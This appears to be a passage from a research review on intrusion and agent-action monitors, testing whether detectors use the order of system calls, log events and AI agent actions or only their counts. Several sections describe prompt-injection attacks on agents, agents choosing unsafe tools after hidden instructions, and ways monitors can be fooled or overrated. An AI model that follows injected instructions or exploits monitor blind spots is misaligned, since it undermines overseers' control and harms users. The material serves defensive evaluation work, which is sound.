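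| Detector | Uses order? | Attacks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call frequencies with simple classifiers | No | 70% | About 20% |
| Four simple statistics per trace | No | 78% | About 20% |
| Stide | Yes | 90% | 23% |
| Hidden Markov model | Yes | 90% | 42% |
| Phrases built from call sequences, with a neural network | Yes | 90% | 13–15% |
| LSTM, a neural network that reads calls in order | Yes | 95% | 16% |

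Wunderlich and colleagues report the LSTM result and the figures for call frequencies. The figures for stide and the hidden Markov model are from *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling* (2016), which takes them from the developers of the phrase method. The result for four statistics follows from error rates in *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018). Each kind of call has a number in the data, and the four statistics are the most frequent call, the least frequent call, the largest number and the smallest number in a trace.

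Learning the phrases that gave higher scores on ADFA-LD took a week, whereas the researchers who used frequencies were looking for a method that needed less computation. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues doubt that experiments on this collection can be compared fairly. For example, Wunderlich and colleagues judged windows of 20 calls instead of whole traces, and they trained their model on half of the attack data, while the phrase method trained only on normal behaviour. They also labelled every window from an attacked process as malicious, although much of what such a process does may be normal. Their network flagged 95% of these windows, so it may have learned to recognise something other than the attacks.

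With false positive rates this high, almost every alarm from any of these detectors would be false where attacks are rare.

Wunderlich and colleagues also measured how much the choice of event types matters. They replaced the 341 system-call names with labels for the seven parts of the operating system that handle the calls, such as memory management and networking. Even with the same kind of network and the calls still in order, detection fell from 95% to 80% and false positives rose from 16% to 24%.

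Reviews of the field generally favour n-grams. Sworna and colleagues classified 24 of their 65 papers as using n-grams and only five as using the frequencies of single calls. They credit n-grams with better detection and fewer false alarms, and frequencies with requiring less computation. They argue that two traces with the same counts may reflect different behaviour.

That doesn't show how often attacks differ from normal traces only in order, and the review's other evidence is mostly indirect. The review covers the methods each paper proposes but leaves out the simpler methods used for comparison, so it can't show how often counts would have done just as well. It does cite one direct comparison, in which a classifier detected attacks more accurately with n-gram frequencies than with single-call frequencies.

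Many of the n-gram detectors in the review differ from a bag of system calls only in counting sequences of two or more calls instead of single calls. Researchers can therefore test the value of call order by changing only the length of the n-grams.

### Direct tests in 2026

*A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework for Host Intrusion Detection* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a new collection of 1,309 harmless and 329 malicious samples. The team trained four standard classifiers on n-grams of one to seven calls. With the calls in their original order, every classifier had its highest F1 on single-call counts. Longer sequences generally did worse, and for a nearest-neighbour classifier F1 fell from 0.909 with single calls to 0.207 with sequences of seven.

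The researchers attribute this to interleaving. The trace mixes calls from processes running at the same time, much as a merged log mixes the actions of several agents. In one ransomware sample, one thread read a file while another overwrote it, and unrelated calls separated the two activities in the trace. Interleaving also creates many n-grams that rarely recur. The published figures imply about 4,900 different pairs of calls in the training data but almost 300,000 different sequences of seven calls, far more than the number of samples.

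Tao and colleagues therefore regrouped the calls by the resource they used, such as a file or a network connection, and kept the original order within each group. In the ransomware trace, this put the calls that read and overwrote the file next to each other. The table shows F1 before and after regrouping.

| Classifier | Single calls, original | Triples, original | Single calls, regrouped | Triples, regrouped |
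|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.885 | 0.924 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.909 | 0.441 | 0.869 | 0.850 |
| Support vector machine | 0.894 | 0.671 | 0.821 | 0.798 |
| Decision tree | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.878 |

Regrouping made triples much more useful. After regrouping, they did better than single calls for XGBoost and the decision tree, though not for the other two classifiers. But the best result with triples only equalled the best result with simple counts from the original traces.

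Small differences in this table are weak evidence about order. Regrouping alone can't change how often each call occurs, yet the scores for single calls fell by 0.01 to 0.07. Something else must have differed, such as the labels, the calls the researchers kept, or the test samples. The published rates imply 93 malicious test samples in the original version and 92 in the regrouped one.

F1 also does not show how the detectors differ in false alarms. With single-call counts from the original traces, XGBoost detected 92.5% of malicious samples and flagged 1.8% of harmless ones, about 7 of 393. With regrouped triples, it detected only 85.9% but raised no false alarms, which could make it far more useful where attacks are rare. However, zero false alarms in 393 harmless samples means only that the true rate is probably below 0.8%, and a stricter threshold might also have reduced false alarms with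 single-call counts.

The researchers' complete system did better than any of these classifiers, detecting 99.2% of malicious samples with 0.46% false positives. It also uses the type of each resource and the relationships between processes, so order alone can't explain its score. Without those relationships, its F1 fell from 0.986 to 0.876, which is lower than XGBoost achieved with simple counts. This suggests that a monitor for AI agents should group the log by customer, file or subtask before looking at the order within each group.

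Sequence methods also depend more on a complete log. If one call is missing, a detector with windows of six can find up to five mismatches around the gap, whereas the count vector changes by one. In *SoK*, a review of how intrusion detectors handle time, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) examined 14 papers on models of host behaviour. These models generally use the order of records within one process or log and ignore their timestamps, and none of the papers states how late or missing records would affect its conclusions. Heinzl and Nissl also report that learned detectors tend to do worse under realistic conditions than their benchmark scores suggest. An attacker who knows what behaviour a detector treats as normal can try to imitate that behaviour, whether the detector uses counts or sequences.

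## How to test whether order carries the signal

A detector that reads events in order can score well without using the order. If the test contains no harm that depends on order, counting events can also be enough to score well. The system-call experiments rarely distinguished these cases. Research on server logs has done more to distinguish them, and its results give reason to be cautious about choosing an agent monitor by its benchmark score.

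### The warning from server logs

A server log records the messages a program writes as it runs. Researchers usually replace each message with an event type, which turns the log into a sequence much like an agent's sequence of actions. In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024) examined six public data sets used to evaluate detectors of unusual sequences. They found that most of the anomalies are not directly related to the order of events, and that simple techniques are enough for high detection rates.

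*Anomaly detection log datasets*, a published collection of code and results, includes a detailed test on HDFS, a data set from a distributed file system. Each sequence holds the events for one block of stored data, and 16,838 of the 575,061 sequences are anomalous. The detectors learned from 1% of the normal sequences.

| What the detector checks | Uses order? | Anomalies detected | False positives | F1 |
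|---|---|---|---|---|
| New event types | No | 36.0% | 0.02% | 0.527 |
| New sequence lengths | No | 37.0% | 0.01% | 0.539 |
| Count vectors | No | 99.0% | 0.25% | 0.956 |
| Pairs of neighbouring events | Yes | 80.4% | 0.24% | 0.854 |
| Triples | Yes | 93.3% | 0.59% | 0.877 |
| Edits needed to match a normal sequence | Yes | 57.6% | 0.10% | 0.716 |

Counts did best partly because normal sequences vary widely in order. The normal sequences come in 21,690 different orders but have only 257 different count vectors. The three most common ones contain the same 22 events and differ only in whether one event comes second, third or fourth.

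Another test on HDFS is to count how many anomalies are rearrangements of normal sequences. Only 316 of the 16,838 anomalous sequences (1.9%) have the same count vector as a normal one, and 17 of these also match a normal sequence in exact order. Knowing the order could therefore resolve at most 299 cases that knowing all the counts could not. A monitor that knew every count vector found in an anomaly, and flagged them all, would catch every anomaly and wrongly flag 230 (0.04%) of the normal sequences. This small overlap is informative because more than half a million sequences share just 666 distinct count vectors.

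### How the labels remove order

Many of these data sets label single log lines. On BGL, a supercomputer log, Landauer and colleagues tested a detector that checks each line on its own and flags it if its event type is missing from a sample of about 44,000 normal lines. The detector caught 99.95% of the anomalous lines and flagged 0.11% of the normal ones.

To test sequence models on such data, researchers cut the log into windows and give each window one label. *Try with Simpler* (2023) states the usual rule, which counts a window as anomalous if it contains at least one anomalous line. If yᵢ is 1 for an anomalous line and 0 for a normal one, the window's label is

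$$y = \max(y_1, \ldots, y_n)$$

The window's label is an order-invariant summary of its line labels, so once the lines are labeled, rearranging them within the window can't change it. An approval rule depends on order, because the payment and the approval are both acceptable actions and the run is harmful only if the payment comes first.

The choice of window also changes the share of windows that are anomalous. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, Le and Zhang (2022) divided Spirit, another supercomputer log, in two ways and tested on the later part each time. With one-hour windows, 81.7% of the test windows were anomalous, compared with only 3.5% with 100-line windows. Precision and F1 depend on this share, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

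HDFS has labels for whole sequences, which could reflect order, but the labellers may have worked from message counts. Wei Xu, who created the data set, provides the manual labels in a file whose lines correspond to the rows of a table of those counts, which suggests this but doesn't prove it. However, nine of the 666 count vectors appear with both normal and anomalous labels, so either something other than the counts influenced the labels or the labelling was inconsistent.

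### What newer comparisons add

*Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) compared 672 combinations of data sets, detectors and data preparation methods. The four detectors learn without labelled examples and ignore event order. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.466 on the Spirit data set to 0.845 on HDFS. A statistical model of the scores explained 37% of their variation when it treated each choice separately, and 70% when it let the effect of each choice depend on the data set.

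One of the detectors counts terms that never occurred in training. Trained on anomaly-free data, it was nearly perfect on Liberty, a supercomputer log, but did badly on a new data set called LO2Token. The log lines typical of failures in LO2Token also occur in normal runs, in much smaller numbers, so a check for new terms misses them. A detector based on weighted frequencies generally did better.

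These results qualify the finding that simple techniques are enough. A simple detector that suits one data set can fail on another, and on some data sets most of the simple detectors did poorly. But the low scores aren't evidence that order would have helped, because labels improved detection without it. A decision tree trained on labelled examples with the same kinds of order-free input averaged an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.574 for the other detectors when their training data also contained anomalies.

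Nyyssölä and colleagues also cite Wu, Li and Khomh, who built a model that can take event occurrence, order and time as separate inputs. In the public data sets they studied, event occurrence mattered most, and order and time added little.

Even a high F1 may show very little. In the Hadoop data set, 43 of the 54 sequences are anomalous, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.89. The tested detectors averaged 0.88, even though the researchers used the labels to choose the best thresholds.

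A benchmark without order-dependent harm can't show whether counts would catch an agent that pays before it has approval. It can also make a sequence model seem to have learned the right order when it has learned only which events are suspicious. This could happen with Leong's data on poisoned agent memory, where a memory lookup before an email distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. Across all 2,520 runs, the first lookup came before the first email whenever both occurred. In these data, a count-based monitor can therefore detect "lookup before email" by checking whether both actions occurred.

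### Pairs of logs with equal counts

The most direct test uses pairs of logs with the same action counts, one harmful and one harmless. A count-based monitor must give both logs the same score, so its AUROC on the whole set is exactly 0.5. If another monitor receives only the event types, in order, and scores the harmful log higher in most pairs, it must be using order. With 100 pairs, a monitor that scores at random will get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time, so getting 75 right would be strong evidence that a monitor uses order.

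The pairs alone don't show that the monitor has learned the right rule, because it might flag any unfamiliar order. A third log with a harmless rearrangement can test this. The office agent's refund provides all three:

| Version of the log | Correct verdict | Count-based monitor | Monitor that flags unfamiliar orders | Monitor that checks approval before payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Allow | Same verdict for all three | Allow | Allow |
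| Looks up the invoice before reading the customer file | Allow | Same verdict for all three | Flag | Allow |
| Pays before requesting approval | Flag | Same verdict for all three | Flag | Flag |

If the monitor also reads the actions' arguments, researchers have to check that this text doesn't reveal the answer on its own. Otherwise, the monitor could succeed by recognising a request to approve a refund that has already been made, wherever the request appears in the log.

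No published agent benchmark appears to consist of pairs of action sequences with the same counts but different orders, though several use related designs. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) runs one script of actions in two simulated worlds that differ in a single fact, such as whether an approval exists. The actions and their order are the same in both worlds, so neither counts nor order can identify the violation. *SameFact* (2026) contains 300 pairs of situations in which the same tool call is safe in one and unsafe in the other because of one fact. Two people reviewed 120 of the pairs, and both approved only 105 on all five criteria, which suggests that it is difficult to construct pairs with exactly one relevant difference.

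*trajectory-judge* (2026) pairs faulty agent runs with the clean runs they came from. In 200 pairs, the fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A language model that read all the steps, with instructions to check each one, distinguished every faulty run from its clean version. A model with the same instructions that received only the reply gave different verdicts in just one pair, which the researchers attribute to randomness in running the model. Equal-count pairs likewise give a count-based monitor identical input for the good run and the bad one.

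Existing benchmarks could supply material for such pairs. *ATBench* (2026) includes paired safe and unsafe runs with one verdict for each run, so researchers could search it for pairs with matching action counts. SafeActBench, from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), tests whether agents gather the required evidence before acting. In 132 of its tasks the actions must follow a fixed order, and in another 132 the agent may use any order that respects the dependencies. The second group could supply the harmless rearrangements, and agents' mistakes some of the harmful ones.

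Pairs of runs with equal action counts can show whether a monitor is able to use order, but not how often it needs to. A test set of only such pairs leaves out every harmful run that a monitor could catch from counts alone. To estimate how often order matters, researchers also need to know what share of real harmful runs can be detected only from their order, or to compare monitors on a representative set of runs.

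### The shuffle test

The shuffle test makes that comparison with one model and two versions of the same logs:

1. Train the model on logs in their original order and test it on new logs in their original order.
2. Train a fresh copy on the same logs with the events shuffled, using a new random order each time the model reads a log. Test it on shuffled versions of the same new logs.
3. Compare the two sets of verdicts, keeping each run's original label.

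A copy of the model trained on shuffled logs can still learn event types, amounts and run length. If a copy trained on the same logs in their original order does better by more than chance would explain, order helped that model on those logs.

Some researchers shuffle only the test logs, which can make order seem essential when it isn't. Suppose harmless runs contain one payment and harmful runs contain nine, so the number of payments separates them perfectly. A detector like stide, trained on unshuffled logs, may flag nearly all the shuffled test logs, including the harmless ones, because their sequences are unfamiliar. Its AUROC might fall to about 0.5, but a model trained on shuffled logs could still learn to separate the runs by the number of payments.

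Shuffling the actions at test time is informative when the scores don't change, because that means the model didn't use their order on those logs, although a different model might have.

The test also needs a strong count-based monitor for comparison. Some sequence models are poor at counting, so a model could do worse on shuffled logs than a simple classifier given the count vector. If the ordered copy beats the shuffled copy but only matches that classifier, order helps this particular model but gives no advantage over counts.

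Researchers have to remove other traces of order. When they shuffle the events, they should leave the timestamps in place so that the timestamps don't reveal the original sequence. Arguments and results can also reveal it. If one payment entry shows a remaining balance of €660 and another shows €320, a language model can probably work out which came first. One solution is to run the test twice, once with event types alone and once with complete entries.

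A partial shuffle can show which part of the order matters. For an agent that handles several customers at once, researchers could randomise how the customers' entries interleave but keep each customer's entries in order. If performance stays the same, the monitor needs only the order within each customer's case. The system-call experiments that regrouped events by file or connection suggest that this distinction can matter.

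In this literature, "shuffling" can also mean reordering a data set before dividing it into training and test data, as Nyyssölä and colleagues did. They shuffled single log lines in four data sets and whole sequences in the other three, without changing the order of events within each sequence. This let the detectors train on data recorded after some of the test data. The decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.867 to 0.950, while the average for the detectors trained without labels barely changed. For a shuffle test, researchers should keep the earlier logs for training and the later ones for testing, and shuffle events only within each log.

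### Differences that can pass for order

A monitor may succeed by picking up on how researchers built the harmful runs. The simplest clue is length. Unusual length alone identified 37% of the HDFS anomalies, and failed agent runs are often longer. Some artificial anomalies change the length directly. Tests of Advani's Trajectory Guard include anomalies with extra steps, and *BabelJudge* (2026) damages agents' runs in nine ways, one of which is repeating steps. To check for this problem, researchers can report how well length alone predicts the label, or compare harmful and harmless runs of equal length.

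A monitor can also detect some harmful runs without using order, because they contain event types that never occur in normal runs. HDFS has 33 event types, and 13 of them never occur in a normal sequence. BabelJudge inserts calls to tools that don't exist, which a monitor could detect from a list of valid tool names. To measure what order adds, researchers should first remove the runs that such a list would catch, or at least report them separately.

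The way anomalies are created can also change action counts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* tests whether a monitor detects when one user's session starts to resemble another's. Runs in AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, are three to five calls long, so the researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks into each session and gave 12 simulated users different mixtures of email, calendar, file and other tasks. In one kind of anomaly, the later tasks in a session came from the user whose mixture differed most. This design is reasonable for testing detection of a stolen account, but it changes how often the session uses each tool. A sequence model that did well on it might have detected only that change.

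When researchers test whether a monitor uses order to check an approval rule, every run, harmful or harmless, should contain both an approval and a payment. If some harmful runs lack the approval, the monitor can catch them by counting actions. Researchers should still include such runs when they estimate overall performance.

### A monitor that learned the wrong contrast

The choice of harmless examples can determine what a monitor learns. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied this with prompt injection, where an agent can be exposed to hidden instructions and ignore them. Sinha used the small model Qwen2.5-7B and 280 cases based on AgentDojo. The agent faced no attack in 40 cases, was attacked but acted safely in 99, and chose an unsafe tool in 141.

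The main monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Sinha trained it to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others, then checked whether it raised an alarm before the agent chose a tool.

| Case | Flagged before the action |
|---|---|
| Attacked, unsafe action | 141 of 141 |
| Attacked, safe action | 99 of 99 |
| No attack | 18 of 40 |

The monitor detected every unsafe case, but it also flagged every case in which the agent resisted the attack. Only 55% of its alarms preceded an unsafe action, barely more than the 50% of all cases that were unsafe. The probe had learned to recognise the attack. It ranked attacked but safe cases above clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC for predicting the unsafe action among attacked cases was only 0.672.

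Sinha then trained monitors only on attacked cases, so the two groups differed in whether the agent complied. A stronger probe reached an AUROC of 0.853. A classifier that used weighted frequencies of words and word pairs in the visible text reached 0.855, so access to the model's internal activity gave no advantage in this test. When Sinha kept all cases of each user task together in either the training or the test data, the probe's score fell to 0.795 and the text classifier's to 0.780. A weaker text classifier scored 0.673 on the same split, and compared with that one alone, the probe would have appeared much better. A sequence-aware monitor can show the same false advantage when it is compared with a poor count-based monitor.

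The retrained monitors were still far from ready for use. When set to catch 90% of the unsafe cases, the stronger probe also flagged 34% of the cases that were attacked but safe. Sinha didn't measure how often it raised false alarms on ordinary cases without attacks.

Training on the original mixture had different effects on other models. With Mistral-7B, the probe predicted unsafe actions fairly well but mostly ranked attacked but safe cases below clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.282. Of the 353 safe cases in that test, 313 involved an attack. With OLMo-2-7B, the probe learned to recognise both attacks and unsafe actions. All three tests used the same benchmark, but they show that readers can't tell from an overall score which difference a monitor has learned.

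The same problem could arise in a test of order. If the harmful runs all come from attacked sessions and the harmless runs from ordinary ones, a sequence model may learn that attacked agents tend to open a particular email first. Adding runs in which the agent opened that email but refused to follow its instructions would show whether the model can recognise harm.

### How many runs a test needs

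Small differences in false positive rates are hard to measure. Suppose a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless runs, a measured rate of 1%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1000}} \approx 0.0031$$

or about 0.3 percentage points. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. If one run in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those, about 16% of its alarms are correct at the lower end of the interval and about 5% at the upper end. The same measured rate is therefore compatible with an almost fourfold difference in the number of false alarms.

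Researchers have to set the threshold using runs outside the test set. If they set it so that the monitor flags exactly 10 of the 1,000 test runs, they have chosen the 1% rate rather than measured it.

Comparing two monitors is more precise when both judge the same runs. Suppose the ordered copy in a shuffle test flags 10 harmless runs and the shuffled copy flags 16. If each judged a different set of 1,000 runs, chance could easily explain the gap. But if both judged the same runs, and the shuffled copy flagged the same 10 plus six more, all six disagreements favour the ordered copy. If the copies were equally good, six disagreements would all favour the same copy only once in 32 tests. With separate test sets, researchers would need about 4,700 harmless runs per monitor for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5%.

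These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but agent benchmarks often repeat a few tasks with small changes. A monitor that misclassifies one version of a task may misclassify them all. For Sinha's stronger probe, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.799 to 0.897 with cases treated as independent and 0.767 to 0.920 with cases grouped by user task. A thousand runs of 50 tasks may therefore provide much less information than one run each of a thousand different tasks.

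## Trained models and rules that read the order of an agent's actions

Researchers have built several monitors that read an agent's actions in order, and have reported high scores for some of them. The published tests rarely show whether order produced those scores, because they don't shuffle the actions or compare logs that have the same action counts in a different order. The best evidence is indirect and comes from what the faulty runs contained and what information the competing monitors received.

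### Trajectory Guard

Advani designed Trajectory Guard to catch plans that don't suit the task and plans whose steps don't fit together. The first attempt, the "bag of steps", ignored order. It turned each step into an embedding, averaged the embeddings, and passed the average to three standard anomaly detectors. None had an F1 above 0.69. Advani attributes these scores to the averaging, which dilutes the wrong steps. In a ten-step run, one wrong step makes up only a tenth of the average.

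The final version reads the steps in order:

1. A small language model turns the task and each step into embeddings.
2. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network with a fixed-size memory that it updates after every step, compresses the run to 128 numbers.
3. A second GRU tries to rebuild the steps from those 128 numbers.
4. A separate network compresses the task to 128 numbers, so that the monitor can compare the task with the run.

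Training uses only normal runs and minimises a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The reconstruction loss measures how far the rebuilt steps are from the real ones. A network that has practised only on normal runs should rebuild abnormal ones less accurately. The contrastive loss concerns the task. If d is distance, t the task, r its own run and r′ a run from another task, the loss is

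$$\max\big(0,\ d(t, r) - d(t, r') + 1\big)$$

It falls to zero once the other run is at least 1 farther from the task than the right run is.

Advani trained the monitor on 5,752 normal runs and tested it on 1,000 normal and 836 faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 made the faulty runs by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal runs. The table compares Trajectory Guard with four language-model judges and the three detectors that used averages. The false positive rates were calculated from the published precision and recall.

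| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | About 5% | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | About 6% | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | About 10% | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2-exp | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | About 23% | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | About 17% | 892 ms |
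| Variational autoencoder on averages | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | About 8% | Not reported |
| One-class support vector machine on averages | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | About 73% | Not reported |
| Isolation forest on averages | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | About 78% | Under 1 ms |

Trajectory Guard performed nearly as well as the best judge and was about 19 times faster. It took 161 ms even without a graphics processor. All four judges are now outdated, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well current language models would do. A false positive rate of 5% is high for routine use, because if one run in a hundred were faulty, only about one alarm in six would be correct.

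The monitor's F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more. Advani attributes the decline to the 128 numbers, which can't hold every detail of a long run. As a result, the network rebuilds long but valid runs badly and raises false alarms.

### Whether order explains the score

The rise in F1 from 0.69 to 0.92 seems to show the value of order, but several other things changed along with it.

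Inserting steps changes the counts as well as the order. In one of Advani's examples, a customer-service agent for a phone company has four steps to complete, including checking roaming charges and upgrading a phone. The faulty version swaps two of these steps and adds two irrelevant ones, a search for new apps and a check for scheduled maintenance on phone masts. A monitor could detect the extra steps, or just that the run is longer, without using order.

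The three detectors that used averages were also weak baselines. Their embeddings had not been trained on agents' plans, and they didn't receive the task, so they could not detect that a maintenance check was irrelevant to it. Two of them flagged a slightly larger share of normal runs than of faulty ones. Flagging every run would have given an F1 of 0.63, which is higher than those two detectors' scores and not far below the third's.

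Advani's other experiments suggest that much of the gain came from the task. An intermediate version fine-tuned the embedding model to match tasks with their runs. It had no recurrent network, and Advani describes it as ignoring the sequence, yet it reached an F1 of about 0.82. Advani also trained the final architecture with one loss at a time and compared the results on the validation set, the runs set aside for tuning:

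| Version of Trajectory Guard | Compares the run with the task? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss only | No | 0.75 |
| Contrastive loss only | Yes | 0.82 |
| Both losses | Yes | 0.92 |

All three versions read the steps in order, so this comparison measures the value of each loss. With the contrastive loss alone, the recurrent network did no better than the version without one. Adding the reconstruction loss helped, but that loss responds to unfamiliar steps as well as to familiar steps in the wrong place.

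Dilution also comes from averaging, not from ignoring order. A monitor could score each step separately and keep the highest score. One wrong step would then count as much in a run of twenty steps as in a run of two, and rearranging the steps would not change the result. A fairer test would shuffle the steps while keeping the embeddings, the task and both losses the same.

Advani also tested the monitor on 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and on 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems. It flagged 86% of the attacked runs and 92% of the failure logs. Neither set included normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both. The runs also came from different sources than the training data, so the monitor may have flagged some only because they looked unfamiliar.

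### Graph models against pooled text

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used 605 harmless runs and 3,797 attacked runs from RAS-Eval. In these attacks, someone changes a tool call's arguments, its result or both.

Zavrak represented each run as a graph, with a point for each tool call. Links join consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where text from one's result reappears in the other's arguments. A graph neural network updates each point with information from its neighbours, then combines all the points into one verdict. Zavrak stored the links without direction, so the network has no information about which of two linked calls came first. Apart from the links for reused text, a run and its exact reversal produce the same graph.

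The other models received only pooled embeddings, which were the average and maximum of each number in the embedding across all calls. These embeddings came from the same small embedding model that Trajectory Guard used, applied to the arguments and results. No task appeared in both the training and the test data.

| Model | Uses links between calls? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.975 |
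| Random forest | No | 0.974 |
| GraphSAGE, a graph network | Yes | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.917 |
| GCN, a graph network | Yes | 0.902 |
| Simple neural network | No | 0.896 |
| GAT, a graph network | Yes | 0.891 |
| Linear support vector machine | No | 0.891 |

The two best monitors were tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. Neither received information about the order of steps. XGBoost caught 92.7% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 7.1%, while GraphSAGE caught 76.9% with a false positive rate of 10.7%. So a monitor can work well without information about order if it learns from labelled attacks, which Advani's detectors didn't have.

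The comparison between the graph networks and the simple neural network, which pooled the same embeddings in the same way, comes closest to testing the effect of structure. Links raised the AUROC by 0.021 for GraphSAGE and 0.006 for GCN, and lowered it by 0.005 for GAT. The scores varied by about as much between repetitions of the same training. The comparison tests only the effect of neighbours, so it can't show what the direction of the sequence would add.

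Detecting these attacks also required little information about order, because the harm was in the text. When GraphSAGE received only each call's tool name, a code for its arguments and the length of its result, its AUROC fell to 0.640. GraphSAGE's success depended on how much text the attacker had changed. In one test it caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both arguments and results, but only 36.8% of those that altered arguments alone, where the change might be a single file path.

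Another possible explanation for the high scores is that the classifiers partly recognised one language model's writing style. That model produced all the attacked runs, while the harmless runs came from eight models. Zavrak checked that tool names and result lengths didn't identify the model, but couldn't rule out that the text did. On ATBench, whose runs typically have only two or three tool calls, the tree ensembles scored 0.758 and 0.784 and GraphSAGE scored 0.762.

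### Training a language model to find the faulty step

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a run and report whether it is faulty and where the first error occurs. They wanted the error's location so that an agent could go back to the step before it instead of starting again.

The training data was made by changing one step of a good run and having a language model continue from there, so that the rest of the run followed from the error. Each faulty run was paired with the good run it came from, for a total of 63,484 runs. The faults were of three types, in roughly equal numbers, and depend on order to different degrees.

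| Fault | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | The agent calls a tool with an invalid argument | The text of the step |
| Inefficiency | The agent cleans the same object twice | Often the counts, since repeated actions raise them |
| Unwarranted continuation | The agent keeps working after a result has said that the task is complete | The order, although the extra actions may also make the run longer |

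The last type is a real example of actions that are harmful only because of where they come in the sequence. An action that is appropriate before the completion message is pointless or risky after it.

The fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for faulty runs and the F1 for normal runs) of 81.8%. The best model without fine-tuning, the original Qwen3-4B, had 70.4%, and the larger Qwen3-8B had 67.9%. The gap was much wider for locating errors. The fine-tuned model identified the right step and described the error recognisably in 53.8% of cases, while no other model exceeded 9.1%. Liu and colleagues required the description because models could reach about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing.

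Every model in this comparison read the steps in order, so the gain measures the effect of training, not of order. A classifier trained on the same labelled runs with their steps shuffled might have caught many of the repeated actions and invalid arguments. Liu and colleagues also held out a random tenth of each task's runs, so a faulty run and its good original may have been on opposite sides of the split.

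A further test left one kind of task, acting in simulated physical environments, out of the training data. On those tasks the monitor still reached a macro-F1 of 83.1%, compared with 83.8% after full training, but its success at locating errors fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The model had evidently learned signs of faulty runs that carry over to new kinds of task, but training on the same kind of task helped it find the exact step where the error occurred.

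### Rules learned from normal runs

A company could write rules about order by hand in a temporal rule language or learn them from past runs, as *TraceAegis* does. Its system gives each tool a level, based mainly on the earliest position at which the tool has appeared in normal runs. The hospital agent always asks for a list of symptoms, then for a recommendation, and then consults one or more departments. The departments share a level because each has come third in some run.

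The system then splits each run into units that contain one tool from each level. A run that consults orthopaedics and then psychiatry becomes "symptoms, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "symptoms, recommendation, psychiatry". The reverse order gives the same two units, so this harmless swap raises no alarm. Consulting a department before asking for the symptoms would raise one. A language model also uses past examples to write a condition for each familiar unit, such as that orthopaedics goes with knee or arm pain, and checks new runs against it.

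The researchers tested the system on the hospital agent and on an agent that submits purchasing requests. With the best language model for each, the system's F1 score was 0.965 on the hospital agent and 0.936 on the purchasing agent. The best language models without the learned rules scored 0.865 and 0.846. Half of the abnormal runs contained unfamiliar sequences of tools, and the other half contained familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain.

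The order of actions can't have helped the system catch familiar sequences, so it needs its conditions for those. How many it caught depended heavily on which language model applied the conditions. For the purchasing agent, the system caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 familiar sequences, depending on which of five language models it used. It caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model.

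The unfamiliar sequences don't test order alone either. Some came from requests outside the agent's purpose, such as searching for sensitive files, which would also change the tools used or their counts. The sequences were also shorter than normal runs. For the hospital agent, they averaged 3.4 calls, compared with 4.7 in normal runs. When the researchers removed the levels, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with one language model and from 0.948 to 0.499 with another. But removing the levels also damaged the conditions. In one example, the language model merged visits to three departments into one confused rule. The fall therefore shows that dividing runs into units helps, and order may account for only part of it.

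A test at a technology company comes closer to showing the harm that action counts can't detect. The agent looked for security flaws in five stages: gathering context, preprocessing, analysing code, checking the result by running the program, and writing the report. In one attack, text hidden in a file made the agent write the report before the check. The report was incomplete or wrong, even though the agent had gone through all five stages. The company's own security team staged the attack, so the test doesn't show how often such attacks occur.

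The system caught 132 of 140 attacks in this test, or 94.3%. The 140 attacks included both reordering and replacing a web address with a script, and the result doesn't separate the two. The reordering also followed a change to the agent's configuration, and that change might have been visible in a fuller log without any check of order.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares runs with a library of suspicious paths. It represents agents and tools as points, and messages and tool calls as arrows. Language models check each point and arrow for problems such as hidden instructions, while the system searches for paths that match the library. If it finds a suspicious path, it repeats the checks with a stricter threshold. If the repeated checks also find nothing, a person decides.

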